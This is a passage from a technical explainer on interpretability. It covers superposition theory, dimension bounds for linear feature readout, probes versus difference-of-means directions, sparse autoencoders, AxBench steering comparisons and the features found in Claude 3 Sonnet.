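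The score correlated more strongly with these counts (r = 0.82) than with how often either half of a pair appeared alone. Scores averaged above 90% once the two halves of a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in the similarly large GPT-J and 4,000 times in a smaller OLMo. In the OLMo models, which have intermediate versions available, reaching the threshold early or late in training made no difference.

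The relation between stars and their constellations fell far below the threshold, averaging about 21 joint appearances. The larger OLMo still gave the right constellation 84% of the time when its prompt contained five examples, yet only 44% of the edits worked. A model can evidently recall facts that this kind of linear map doesn't capture, and how it does so is an open question. The study also doesn't establish whether frequency causes linearity, because Merullo and colleagues did not train models on data with altered frequencies, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways.

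### The theory and the experiments concern different layers

Like the theory of Park and colleagues, these proofs start from the product λ · γ, so they cover only the last layer. Most experiments, however, find the clearest linear structure well before that layer. Lee and colleagues, for example, report that probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and then get worse. Probes for the location of a place or the date of an event stop improving about halfway through the layers, and political leaning is also easiest to read and change in the middle layers.

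More surprisingly, the nonlinear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones. This doesn't contradict the proofs, which concern idealised concepts that words express in matching pairs, whereas the exceptions include the numbers in an addition problem. But it means one can't cite the proofs to justify a probe or a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer.

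The argument that a direction is easy to read does apply to the middle layers, since later layers read from each of them. But it is informal and doesn't explain why linear structure should be clearest halfway through the network. The work on fact frequency doesn't explain this either. Its maps start from a middle layer, but it reports a correlation and offers no theory of why the map should be linear.

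### How can there be more features than dimensions?

A model whose residual stream has a few thousand dimensions presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that, so it can't give each one its own orthogonal direction. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to find out when superposition arises.

Their network receives a list x of feature amounts and compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx. The columns of W are the features' directions W_1, W_2 and so on. It then tries to rebuild the original list as

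x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

This takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. The features are artificial. Each is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features are more important than others, meaning errors on them count for more in training.

Suppose the network has two features and only one dimension. It can give feature 1 the direction +1 and feature 2 the direction −1. If only feature 1 is present, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8. The two dot products are 0.8 and −0.8, and after the ReLU the output is (0.8, 0), which is correct. If feature 2 is also present, with value 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features. The usefulness of this arrangement depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present 5% of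 the time, independently of the other, exactly one is present in 9.5% of cases and both in only 0.25%.

This arrangement needs the ReLU. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

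For a network without the ReLU, one can write the training error, up to details, as

sum over i of I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + sum over i ≠ j of I_j (W_i · W_j)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i and |W_i| is the length of its vector. The first sum gets smaller as more features receive a vector of length 1. The second is the cost of interference, and it gets larger as the vectors overlap. For a linear network, the gain from an extra feature never exceeds the interference it causes once the dimensions run out. The ReLU changes the balance. When only one feature is present, a negative overlap produces a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero, so only positive overlaps do any harm.

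### The shapes that features form

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

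Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature leaks about 0.31 of its amount into each neighbour. The network removes much of this leak with a negative constant b, and makes the vectors longer to make up for what b subtracts from the correct reading. The other two corners are 144 degrees away and have negative overlaps, which the ReLU removes even without b.

In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features sorted themselves into groups with similar shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies:

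D_i = |W_i|² / (sum over every j, including i, of the squared projection of W_j onto feature i's direction)

In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, this fraction is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, as expected for five features that share two dimensions. It is 1/2 for a pair of opposite directions, 2/3 for a triangle and 3/4 for a tetrahedron. As the team varied the sparsity, features clustered at these values and jumped from one to another instead of changing smoothly. The arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons repelling each other arrange themselves on a sphere.

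The network tended to make features that often occur together orthogonal, which avoids interference when both are present. If there was no room for that, it placed them side by side. Features that never occur together tended to end up in opposite directions. If real models do the same, the angle between two concepts' directions partly reflects how often the concepts occur together, not only how similar their meanings are.

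Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly peculiar to their toy model. They also chose the toy model's features themselves, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things, like the one that responds to citations, dialogue and Korean text, doesn't prove that a model uses superposition. Shi and colleagues note that perfectly orthogonal features also produce such neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons. The toy models show that superposition can arise from ordinary training when features are rare.

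### Storing a feature and reading it

Many more directions fit in a high-dimensional space than in the pentagon's two dimensions. By a standard argument, d dimensions have room for m directions whose dot products are all smaller than μ, as long as the natural logarithm of m is below dμ²/4. For the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, this guarantees room for about 28,000 directions when μ is 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ when μ is 0.2.

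We can't tell from these numbers how many features a model can use, because leaks from several features add up. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are enough when up to k features are present at once. They distinguish two properties that people often treat as one. Let z be the list of all m feature amounts for a text, nearly all of them zero.

- **Linear representation:** the activation is Az, where column i of the matrix A is the vector a_i that the model adds for feature i.
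- **Linear accessibility:** each feature has a probe vector b_i whose dot product with the activation is within ε of the true amount z_i, for every possible z with at most k nonzero entries.

The vector that reads a feature can differ from the vector that stores it. In the earlier example, "cat" was stored as c = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "happy" as g = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" with c from the activation 2c + g = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8) gave 2.48 instead of 2. The probe (5/3, 0, 0) is orthogonal to g and gives exactly 2. Likewise, the probe (0, 0, 1.25) is orthogonal to c and gives exactly 1 for "happy". Interference stays small when each probe is nearly orthogonal to the other features' storage vectors.

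Garg and colleagues use this to construct a working code in which all the storage vectors point in almost the same direction, as do all the probes, and each feature's probe is nearly orthogonal to its own storage vector. Such codes need long vectors. If all the vectors have a length close to 1 and the errors are small, each feature's storage vector and probe must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. The picture of one direction per concept therefore depends on a limit on vector length, in addition to linear representation and accessibility.

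### How many dimensions does this take?

If any decoding method is allowed, the number of dimensions needed is k log(m/k), up to a constant factor. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements. The decoder chooses the list of amounts with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. For a suitable matrix A, this recovers z exactly, but the search is a nonlinear computation that no single dot product can perform.

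With linear decoding, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of k. Garg and colleagues prove that order k² log m dimensions are enough and at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

The proof that about k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k features together add less than k × ε/k = ε to any reading. Keeping every overlap below a limit μ takes about (log m)/μ² dimensions, and setting μ = ε/k gives (k² log m)/ε².

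The other direction of the proof is harder, because the probes may differ from the storage vectors. The dot products b_i · a_j form a table with m rows and m columns. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own feature. The table's rank, the number of independent rows, can't exceed the number of dimensions d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table with such a diagonal and tiny entries everywhere else must have a high rank. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair with an overlap greater than ε/k.

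Turán's theorem, a result about points connected by lines, then implies that with so many clashing pairs, some probe must clash with at least 2k features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so a text with exactly k of the corresponding features would make the probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

For a million features with 10 active, these expressions give about 115 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and between 500 and 1,382 for linear decoding, using natural logarithms and no constant factors. These figures only indicate the scale. Keeping the constants in the random construction and allowing errors of up to 0.5 raises the 1,382 to about 22,000.

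A more realistic case is 34 million features, the size of the largest dictionary that researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 300 active. The upper bound is then about 1.56 million dimensions, far more than the stream of any model described so far. That many dimensions are enough, but fewer might be too, so the upper bound doesn't show that the features can't fit. Only the lower bound could show that, and it requires ε to be larger than √5 × k^1.5/√m. With a million features and 10 active, this threshold is 0.07, which is small enough not to matter. With 34 million and 300, it is 1.99, which makes the lower bound useless, since the amounts lie between −1 and 1 and a probe that always output zero would never be wrong by more than 1.

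The paper has a second lower bound for features that are simply present or absent. Its stated condition, that k is smaller than √m, holds here, but the proof's use of Alon's theorem seems to require more than k²(4k + 1) features, which is about 108 million when k is 300. Therefore, neither result excludes the case.

### The worst case and the typical case

This second bound also applies to readouts with an added constant and a ReLU. It is consistent with the toy models, where the ReLU made superposition possible, because the two define success differently. The toy networks were trained to minimise average error, so they could store two features in one dimension even though this gave a bad result on the rare occasions when both were present. Garg and colleagues require the readout to work for every combination of up to k features, including combinations that no text will ever contain.

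Leaks from different features also tend to cancel. Suppose 300 other features are present and each leaks 0.01 into a reading. If all the leaks have the same sign, the total error is 3. If the signs are random, it is typically about √300 × 0.01, or 0.17.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this into a theorem. For random directions and any one fixed set of k active features, order k log m dimensions are enough for linear decoding to succeed with high probability. The requirement now grows with k instead of its square:

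| What must work | Order of dimensions | 1 million features, 10 active | 34 million features, 300 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoding, every combination | k log(m/k) | 115 | 3,491 |
| Linear decoding, one typical combination | k log m | 138 | 5,203 |
| Linear decoding, every combination: necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | condition fails |
| Linear decoding, every combination: enough | k² log m | 1,382 | 1.56 million |

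If we allow errors of up to 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, and assume no other noise, Vompa's formula shows that about 1,500 dimensions are enough to store a million concepts as directions and read a typical set of ten with dot products. That fits easily into the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B. For 34 million concepts with 300 present, the formula gives about 54,000 dimensions, roughly 13 times that model's width. A narrower stream might still work, because the formula gives a sufficient number of dimensions, not necessarily the minimum, and Vompa calls the inequality behind it conservative.

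The theorem assumes random directions, but training doesn't choose directions at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. The overlap helps in texts that contain both, because each concept strengthens the reading of the other, but it could cause errors in a text about Christmas in July. Errors on such unusual combinations would hardly change an average error measured on typical text.

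A model may also be able to use features that a dot product cannot read. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can decode nonlinearly over several steps, which could let them pack features more densely than a linear probe or a standard sparse autoencoder could recover.

A network must also compute new features from the ones it stores. According to Shi and colleagues, for some families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute any task in the family needs wider layers than one that only stores the answers. Interference also affects the weights that connect features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central obstacle to understanding a model's computations beyond single examples. The figures in the table are about storing and reading features, so they may overstate how many a model of a given width can use.

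## How is a direction found and matched to a concept?

One way to find a direction is to start from a concept, collect texts with and without it, and compare the model's activations on the two groups. Difference of means and linear probes both work this way. A sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands or millions of directions from unlabelled text, and researchers then have to find out what each one represents.

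### Two ways to use labelled texts

Suppose we want a direction for sadness. We run sad texts and other texts through the model, record the activation at one layer (often only for the last token) and average each group. The difference of means is

v = (mean activation on the sad texts) − (mean activation on the other texts)

which researchers usually divide by its length. The dot product x · v then measures sadness in a new activation x, and adding a multiple of v to x should make the output sadder. In practice, as Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) describe in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers compute one such vector for each layer and token position, and keep the one that steers best or does best on some numerical criterion.

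A linear probe is a classifier that turns an activation into a probability that the text is sad:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts the vector w and the constant b to minimise the average cross-entropy over the texts, where the cross-entropy is −log p for a sad text and −log(1 − p) for any other. The probe's direction is w divided by its length.

The two methods can give different directions for the same texts. Say a model stores sadness along (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8). We have four texts, in which the amount of sadness is 1 or 0 and the amount of formality is 1 or −1:

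| Text | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sad, formal | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| sad, informal | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| not sad, formal | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| not sad, informal | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | 0 |

The sad texts average (1, 0) and the others (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 0), exactly the direction that stores sadness. But this direction detects sadness poorly because formality also affects a text's projection onto it. The formal text that isn't sad scores higher than the informal sad text. The best probe points along (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to formality, and it separates the two groups perfectly.

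The difference of means is better for steering, because adding (1, 0) increases sadness by one unit and changes nothing else. The probe's direction equals 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8), so adding it makes the text sadder but also less formal.

One standard definition of the best linear classifier gives the direction S⁻¹v, where v is the difference between the two groups' mean activations and the matrix S describes how activations scatter within each group. Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. Pham and colleagues note that this direction is the same as that of v when the scatter is equal in all directions.

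The difference of means came out right only because each group had as many formal texts as informal ones. With only the informal sad text and the formal text that isn't sad, the difference would be (0.4, −0.8) − (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.2, −1.6), which is almost entirely about formality. The best probe for those two texts points the same way. Karlekar and colleagues point out that such a direction can score well on its training texts but fail when the two properties stop occurring together.

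### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It has an encoder, which computes an amount for each SAE feature, and a decoder, which uses the amounts to rebuild the activation. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

for each SAE feature i, and the decoder computes

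x̂ = b_0 + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_F(x) d_F

where F is the number of SAE features. Training chooses the vectors e_i and d_i and the constants to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum over i of f_i(x) × |d_i|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The penalty selects among the many combinations of directions that would rebuild the same activation. For an activation of length 2, the penalty is at least 2λ for any such combination, and exactly 2λ only if every direction used points the same way as the activation. Training therefore favours directions along which activations often lie. Without the factor |d_i|, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making every f_i tiny and every d_i long.

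If a single SAE feature with a unit vector accounts for an activation, the penalty makes the amount that minimises the loss λ/2 smaller than the true one, an error known as shrinkage. The penalty can also favour merging concepts. It is 3λ when 2c + h is built from the orthogonal "cat" and "happy" directions, but would be only √5 × λ, or about 2.24λ, with a dedicated "happy cat" direction. Gemma Scope, a set of open autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, instead penalises the number of active SAE features. It also uses a modified ReLU that sets amounts below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

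The vectors d_i are the columns of the decoder's matrix. Researchers call each one a feature direction when it is scaled to length 1, because it is what the SAE feature contributes to the activation. The encoder vector e_i only has to detect the feature, so, like the best probe for sadness, it may tilt away from the feature's direction to cancel leaks from other features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives this reason for using the decoder, based on earlier work on interpreting classifiers of brain scans.

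The ReLU also makes every amount zero or positive, so a sparse autoencoder would need separate SAE features for singular and plural, whereas a single probe for grammatical number can give positive values for plural and negative values for singular. Researchers can still set an amount to a negative value by hand, which adds a negative multiple of the direction.

Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms than sparse autoencoders for finding feature directions, but worried that these might recover features the model cannot access. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transformer's feed-forward layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

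### Attaching a label

A direction found from labelled texts takes its name from the labels, but that name may be wrong, as when a direction labelled "sadness" turned out to represent formality. An SAE feature has only an index number until someone describes it.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) summarises the usual procedure. A language model reads texts that activate the SAE feature, especially those that activate it most strongly, and writes a description of the feature. Another model then uses the description to predict where the SAE feature will be active in new texts, and the accuracy of these predictions is the description's score.

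Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus directly score how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it. The scores ranged from 3, if the feature "cleanly identifies the activating text", to 0, if the description was irrelevant. They tested four SAE features with straightforward descriptions, using about 1,000 activations of each. The text matched the descriptions very well when activations were strong, but less well when they were weak. Weak activations might reflect the model's uncertainty, related concepts, interference, or flaws in the autoencoder or the label.

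Researchers often start with a concept and look for a matching SAE feature. The simplest way is to give the model a relevant prompt and see which features are active. In the largest autoencoder, the five features most active on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases with "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Using several prompts and discarding features that are also active on unrelated prompts both help to narrow the list.

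A direction that matches a concept on one set of texts may not match it on another. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work on an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset used to study it.

### Does the feature fire whenever the concept is there?

An SAE feature can have high specificity but low sensitivity. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful request" is active on 100 texts, 95 of which contain harmful requests. Its specificity is 95%. But if the whole collection has 1,000 texts containing harmful requests, its sensitivity is only 9.5%, and a researcher who reads only the 100 activating texts can't discover this.

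Measuring sensitivity requires a fair sample of texts that contain the concept, chosen without regard to the SAE feature. Such a sample is difficult to collect for rare or abstract concepts. Failures are also ambiguous. If an SAE feature labeled "harmful requests" stays inactive on a harmful request, the feature may have missed a case, or the label may be too broad because the feature only represents, say, requests about weapons.

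Tian and colleagues test an SAE feature without using its description. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate the feature, ask it for 10 similar ones, and count how many of these also activate the feature. They tested a sparse autoencoder with a million features on one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Of 1,347 features with descriptions that scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

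The new texts seem to be fair tests. Human raters judged 79% of those that failed to activate the SAE feature to be indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of further texts that did activate it. Only about 6% of the well-described SAE features had poor sensitivity by this measure, but the true share could be higher because the team had dropped nearly 8,000 of the 10,000 SAE features it sampled. The dropped features were too rare or stopped responding when the example texts were shortened.

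Average sensitivity was lower in larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which, for example, an SAE feature for mathematics stays inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active feature can incur a smaller penalty than two.

### Testing what a direction does

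The texts that activate a direction show only what it responds to. Bricken and colleagues point out that training a sparse autoencoder does not use a direction's effects on the model's output, so those effects are an independent check on the direction's label.

The simplest intervention replaces the activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength. Clamping, in contrast, fixes an SAE feature at a chosen amount c. Templeton and colleagues split x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, change one amount in the reconstruction, and add the error back. Everything else cancels out, so the result is

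x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

Clamping sets an SAE feature to the same value at every token, rather than adding the same vector to each token's activations. Templeton and colleagues clamped at every token and usually tried values up to 10 times the feature's highest observed activation, positive or negative. Interesting results typically required values outside the normal range, perhaps because related features would normally be active too. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

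Ablation is clamping with c = 0, which subtracts f_i(x) d_i. If a large positive clamp makes the model write about bridges, the direction can produce that behaviour, but perhaps only at amounts that never occur naturally. Ablation instead tests whether the model relies on the SAE feature when answering an ordinary prompt, which it did if removing the feature changes the answer.

Ablation is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for every active SAE feature at every token. A 15-token prompt with 200 active SAE features per token would take 3,000 runs. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects at once. Let L be the score of one possible next token minus that of another, such as "Sacramento" minus "Albany". Its gradient g gives the rate at which L changes as each entry of the activation changes. Removing f_i(x) d_i should then reduce L by roughly

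f_i(x) × (d_i · g)

For example, if the amount is 4 and d_i · g is 0.5, ablation should reduce L by about 2. The estimate assumes that L changes at a constant rate, so it fails if, for instance, a later neuron's ReLU switches off partway.

On two prompts for Claude 3 Sonnet, the attributions of SAE features had a correlation of about 0.81 with the true effects of ablating those features. The features' activations had a correlation of only 0.12 with these effects, so the most active features are often not the ones that affect the output most. One of the prompts asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. On that prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. Templeton and colleagues called this example "somewhat cherry-picked".

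### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features with differences of means in seven cases. They computed each difference from only one or two texts with the concept and one or two without, mostly the same texts they had used to find the SAE feature. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the difference of means steered the model as well as the SAE feature did. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code, only the SAE feature worked, although the team tuned the strength of the difference-of-means vector by hand. They also couldn't interpret the difference-of-means directions from the texts that activated them most.

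This comparison favoured the sparse autoencoder for two reasons. Templeton and colleagues had picked seven cases in which their SAE features already steered successfully. Also, a difference between only one or two texts on each side includes every accidental difference in topic, length and wording. They acknowledged that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. It provides 144 training texts per concept, half of which contain the concept. Averaging the 72 texts on each side makes random differences about 8.5 (√72) times smaller than in a single pair. In one test, each method has to detect the concept in new texts. The result is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the other test, a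 language model rates steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which are whether they include the concept, whether they follow the user's instruction, and how fluent they are. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
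| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference of means beat the SAE features on both tests, even though every concept in the benchmark was the label of an SAE feature. But most of the gap in detection comes from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the SAE feature that best separated the training texts, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They attribute the poor results partly to the limits of automatic labelling. The detection test is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

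Choosing better detectors did not improve steering. Likewise, the linear probe had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. The sadness example suggests that this is because adding the direction that best detects a concept can also change other properties.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) find a similar split among SAE features. Some mainly respond to certain input tokens, others mainly make certain output tokens more likely, and few do both. One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary". Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary", rather than write about anything primary. Steering with a feature for "hair" in a later layer produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

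To find the second kind, Arad and colleagues multiply an SAE feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it should promote, then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt and check whether those tokens become more likely. Keeping only SAE features that passed this check raised the steering score on the larger Gemma model from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the same layers. The filtered scores leave out concepts whose SAE features failed the check, whereas the LoRA scores cover all 500 concepts.

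Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched SAE features to these tags and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. On several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA but worse than a prompt. Dropping a check like Arad's from the selection made little difference, so a good label may be enough. However, their procedure picks concepts that the autoencoder represents well, so the results are little evidence of how it would do on a concept chosen in advance.

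A concept may also be spread over several SAE features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using only the SAE features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering, and that other features close to the probe's direction steer about as well as the top-scoring ones.

The results therefore differ mainly because the studies gave the simpler methods different numbers of examples and chose SAE features in different ways. For a known concept with a hundred or so labelled texts, the evidence favours the difference of means or a trained direction such as ReFT-r1 over an SAE feature picked by its automatic label. The main argument for SAEs is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues give the example of Othello-GPT, where researchers first probed for disc colour because they assumed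 the model represented it. An SAE would not have required that assumption. But they also cite a report by Robert Aizi in which SAEs found only 9 of Othello-GPT's 180 board-state features.

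## Which token and concept directions were found in Claude 3 Sonnet?

Before Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May 2024, researchers had mostly tried sparse autoencoders on small models, such as the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet as a commercial product eleven weeks earlier. The team studied the version that customers were using, which had been further trained to act as an assistant.

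According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025 and now recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. A preprint of the study appeared in May 2026, but it reports the same experiments from 2024. Outsiders can't repeat them because the model is proprietary and the study doesn't give its size, so independent checks have to use other models.

### One layer and three dictionaries

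Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream at a single point, halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The stream has fewer entries than a feed-forward layer has neurons, so training on it takes less compute. They also chose the stream because a model may build up one concept over several layers. An autoencoder trained on the output of one of those layers would capture only part of the concept, whereas the stream contains the sum of the parts added so far, though not those that later layers add.

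"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports on three sparse autoencoders trained on Sonnet's activations on text similar to its pretraining data. Their training set contained no images and no chats between a user and the assistant.

| Dictionary | SAE features | Dead | Live SAE features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

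A "dead" SAE feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of these features may just be rare, since a feature that is active once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of being absent from the sample. But if none of the dead features work, the largest dictionary had only about 11 times as many working features as the smallest, despite being 32 times the size.

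In each of the three dictionaries, fewer than 300 SAE features were active on an average token. Together, these features explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The dictionaries may therefore miss a good deal of what the residual stream contains at this layer.

Templeton and colleagues had no direct way to measure how good a dictionary was, so they used the training loss as a substitute. Dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features. The loss fell roughly as a power law as they used more computing power, and they used this trend to decide how long to train the largest autoencoder. But they say they don't know how best to balance accuracy against sparsity, or how they would recognise a good balance. They also think they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. Even the largest dictionary had features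 for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could name all of them.

### From the word to the landmark

A single token can activate SAE features at several levels of abstraction. The five features most active on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", listed earlier, ranged from the word "bridge" in several languages to landmarks in general. The strongest was the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself.

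The model can recognise the word "bridge" from the token "Bridge" alone, but it needs the preceding words to recognise the landmark. Attention layers must therefore have brought information about "Golden Gate" into the residual stream at "Bridge" by the middle layer. The stream then represents both the word and the landmark, as one would expect if layers add to it without erasing its contents.

Some SAE features had little to do with meaning. One group responded to particular positions in a list, whether the list contained numbers, letters or names. On a prompt containing several short lists, these features were inactive on the first line, probably because the model had not yet identified the text as lists. Other features responded to elements of Python syntax. They also responded somewhat to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

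Other SAE features represented concepts, including countries and people such as Margaret Thatcher and Rosalind Franklin. Many of the country features were active on descriptions of the country as well as on its name, unlike a feature for a single token.

Directions for related concepts also tended to lie close together. Near the Golden Gate Bridge direction, Templeton and colleagues found directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Directions for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Anthropic's summary of the study also lists the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in San Francisco, among the nearby concepts. The team has little in common with the bridge, but texts about San Francisco mention both.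 The toy models also placed features that often co-occur side by side when they had too few dimensions.

A label does not always show whether a direction stands for a word or a concept. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated parts of the Claude 3 Sonnet study on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using public sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. Near the end of the model, they found a feature labeled "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff".

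They then gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, in which five people lower something. Without steering, the model soon mentioned a coffin. When they steered strongly against the "coffee" feature, it wrote "casket" instead, so the steering had removed the word "coffin" but not the concept. Another SAE feature, supposedly for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was equally active on a camera's exposure setting.

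These errors come from smaller dictionaries and a different model, so we can't infer from them how many of Sonnet's features had misleading labels. But the usual labelling procedure could produce the same error in any model. If nearly all the texts that activate a feature are about coffee, a language model given those texts will naturally label the feature "coffee".

### Do the labels hold beyond typical English text?

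The four SAE features that Claude 3 Opus scored on the scale from 0 to 3 were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Their weak activations matched the descriptions less well than the strong ones, but many were still related. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature responded strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and even to wormholes, and weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. This looks more like a loose association than random noise. The four features are not a fair sample, however, because Templeton and colleagues chose them for their straightforward meanings. (They did check some of the scores by hand, and randomly chosen SAE features also scored higher on this scale than randomly chosen neurons.)

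To see whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature depended on English, the team took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English text in parentheses. In every example, the feature had a higher average activation than any other SAE feature. This is also a small test of the feature's sensitivity.

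The same SAE feature was active on pictures of the bridge, which is more surprising because the sparse autoencoder had learned its directions from text alone. Sonnet, which accepts images as input, apparently represents a photograph of the bridge partly along the direction it uses for the name. This also makes it less likely that the direction was an accident of the autoencoder's training text.

Images also activated a set of SAE features that had little to do with their content, so the team discarded every feature that was active on a picture of Taylor Swift. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top four remaining features were the bridge feature, two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and one for landmarks and nature trails. An SAE feature for backdoors in computer code, which give an intruder secret access, was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery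 concealing a USB drive.

The team picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. The examples therefore show that a direction learned from text can respond to the right images, but they don't measure how often it misses one or responds to a wrong one.

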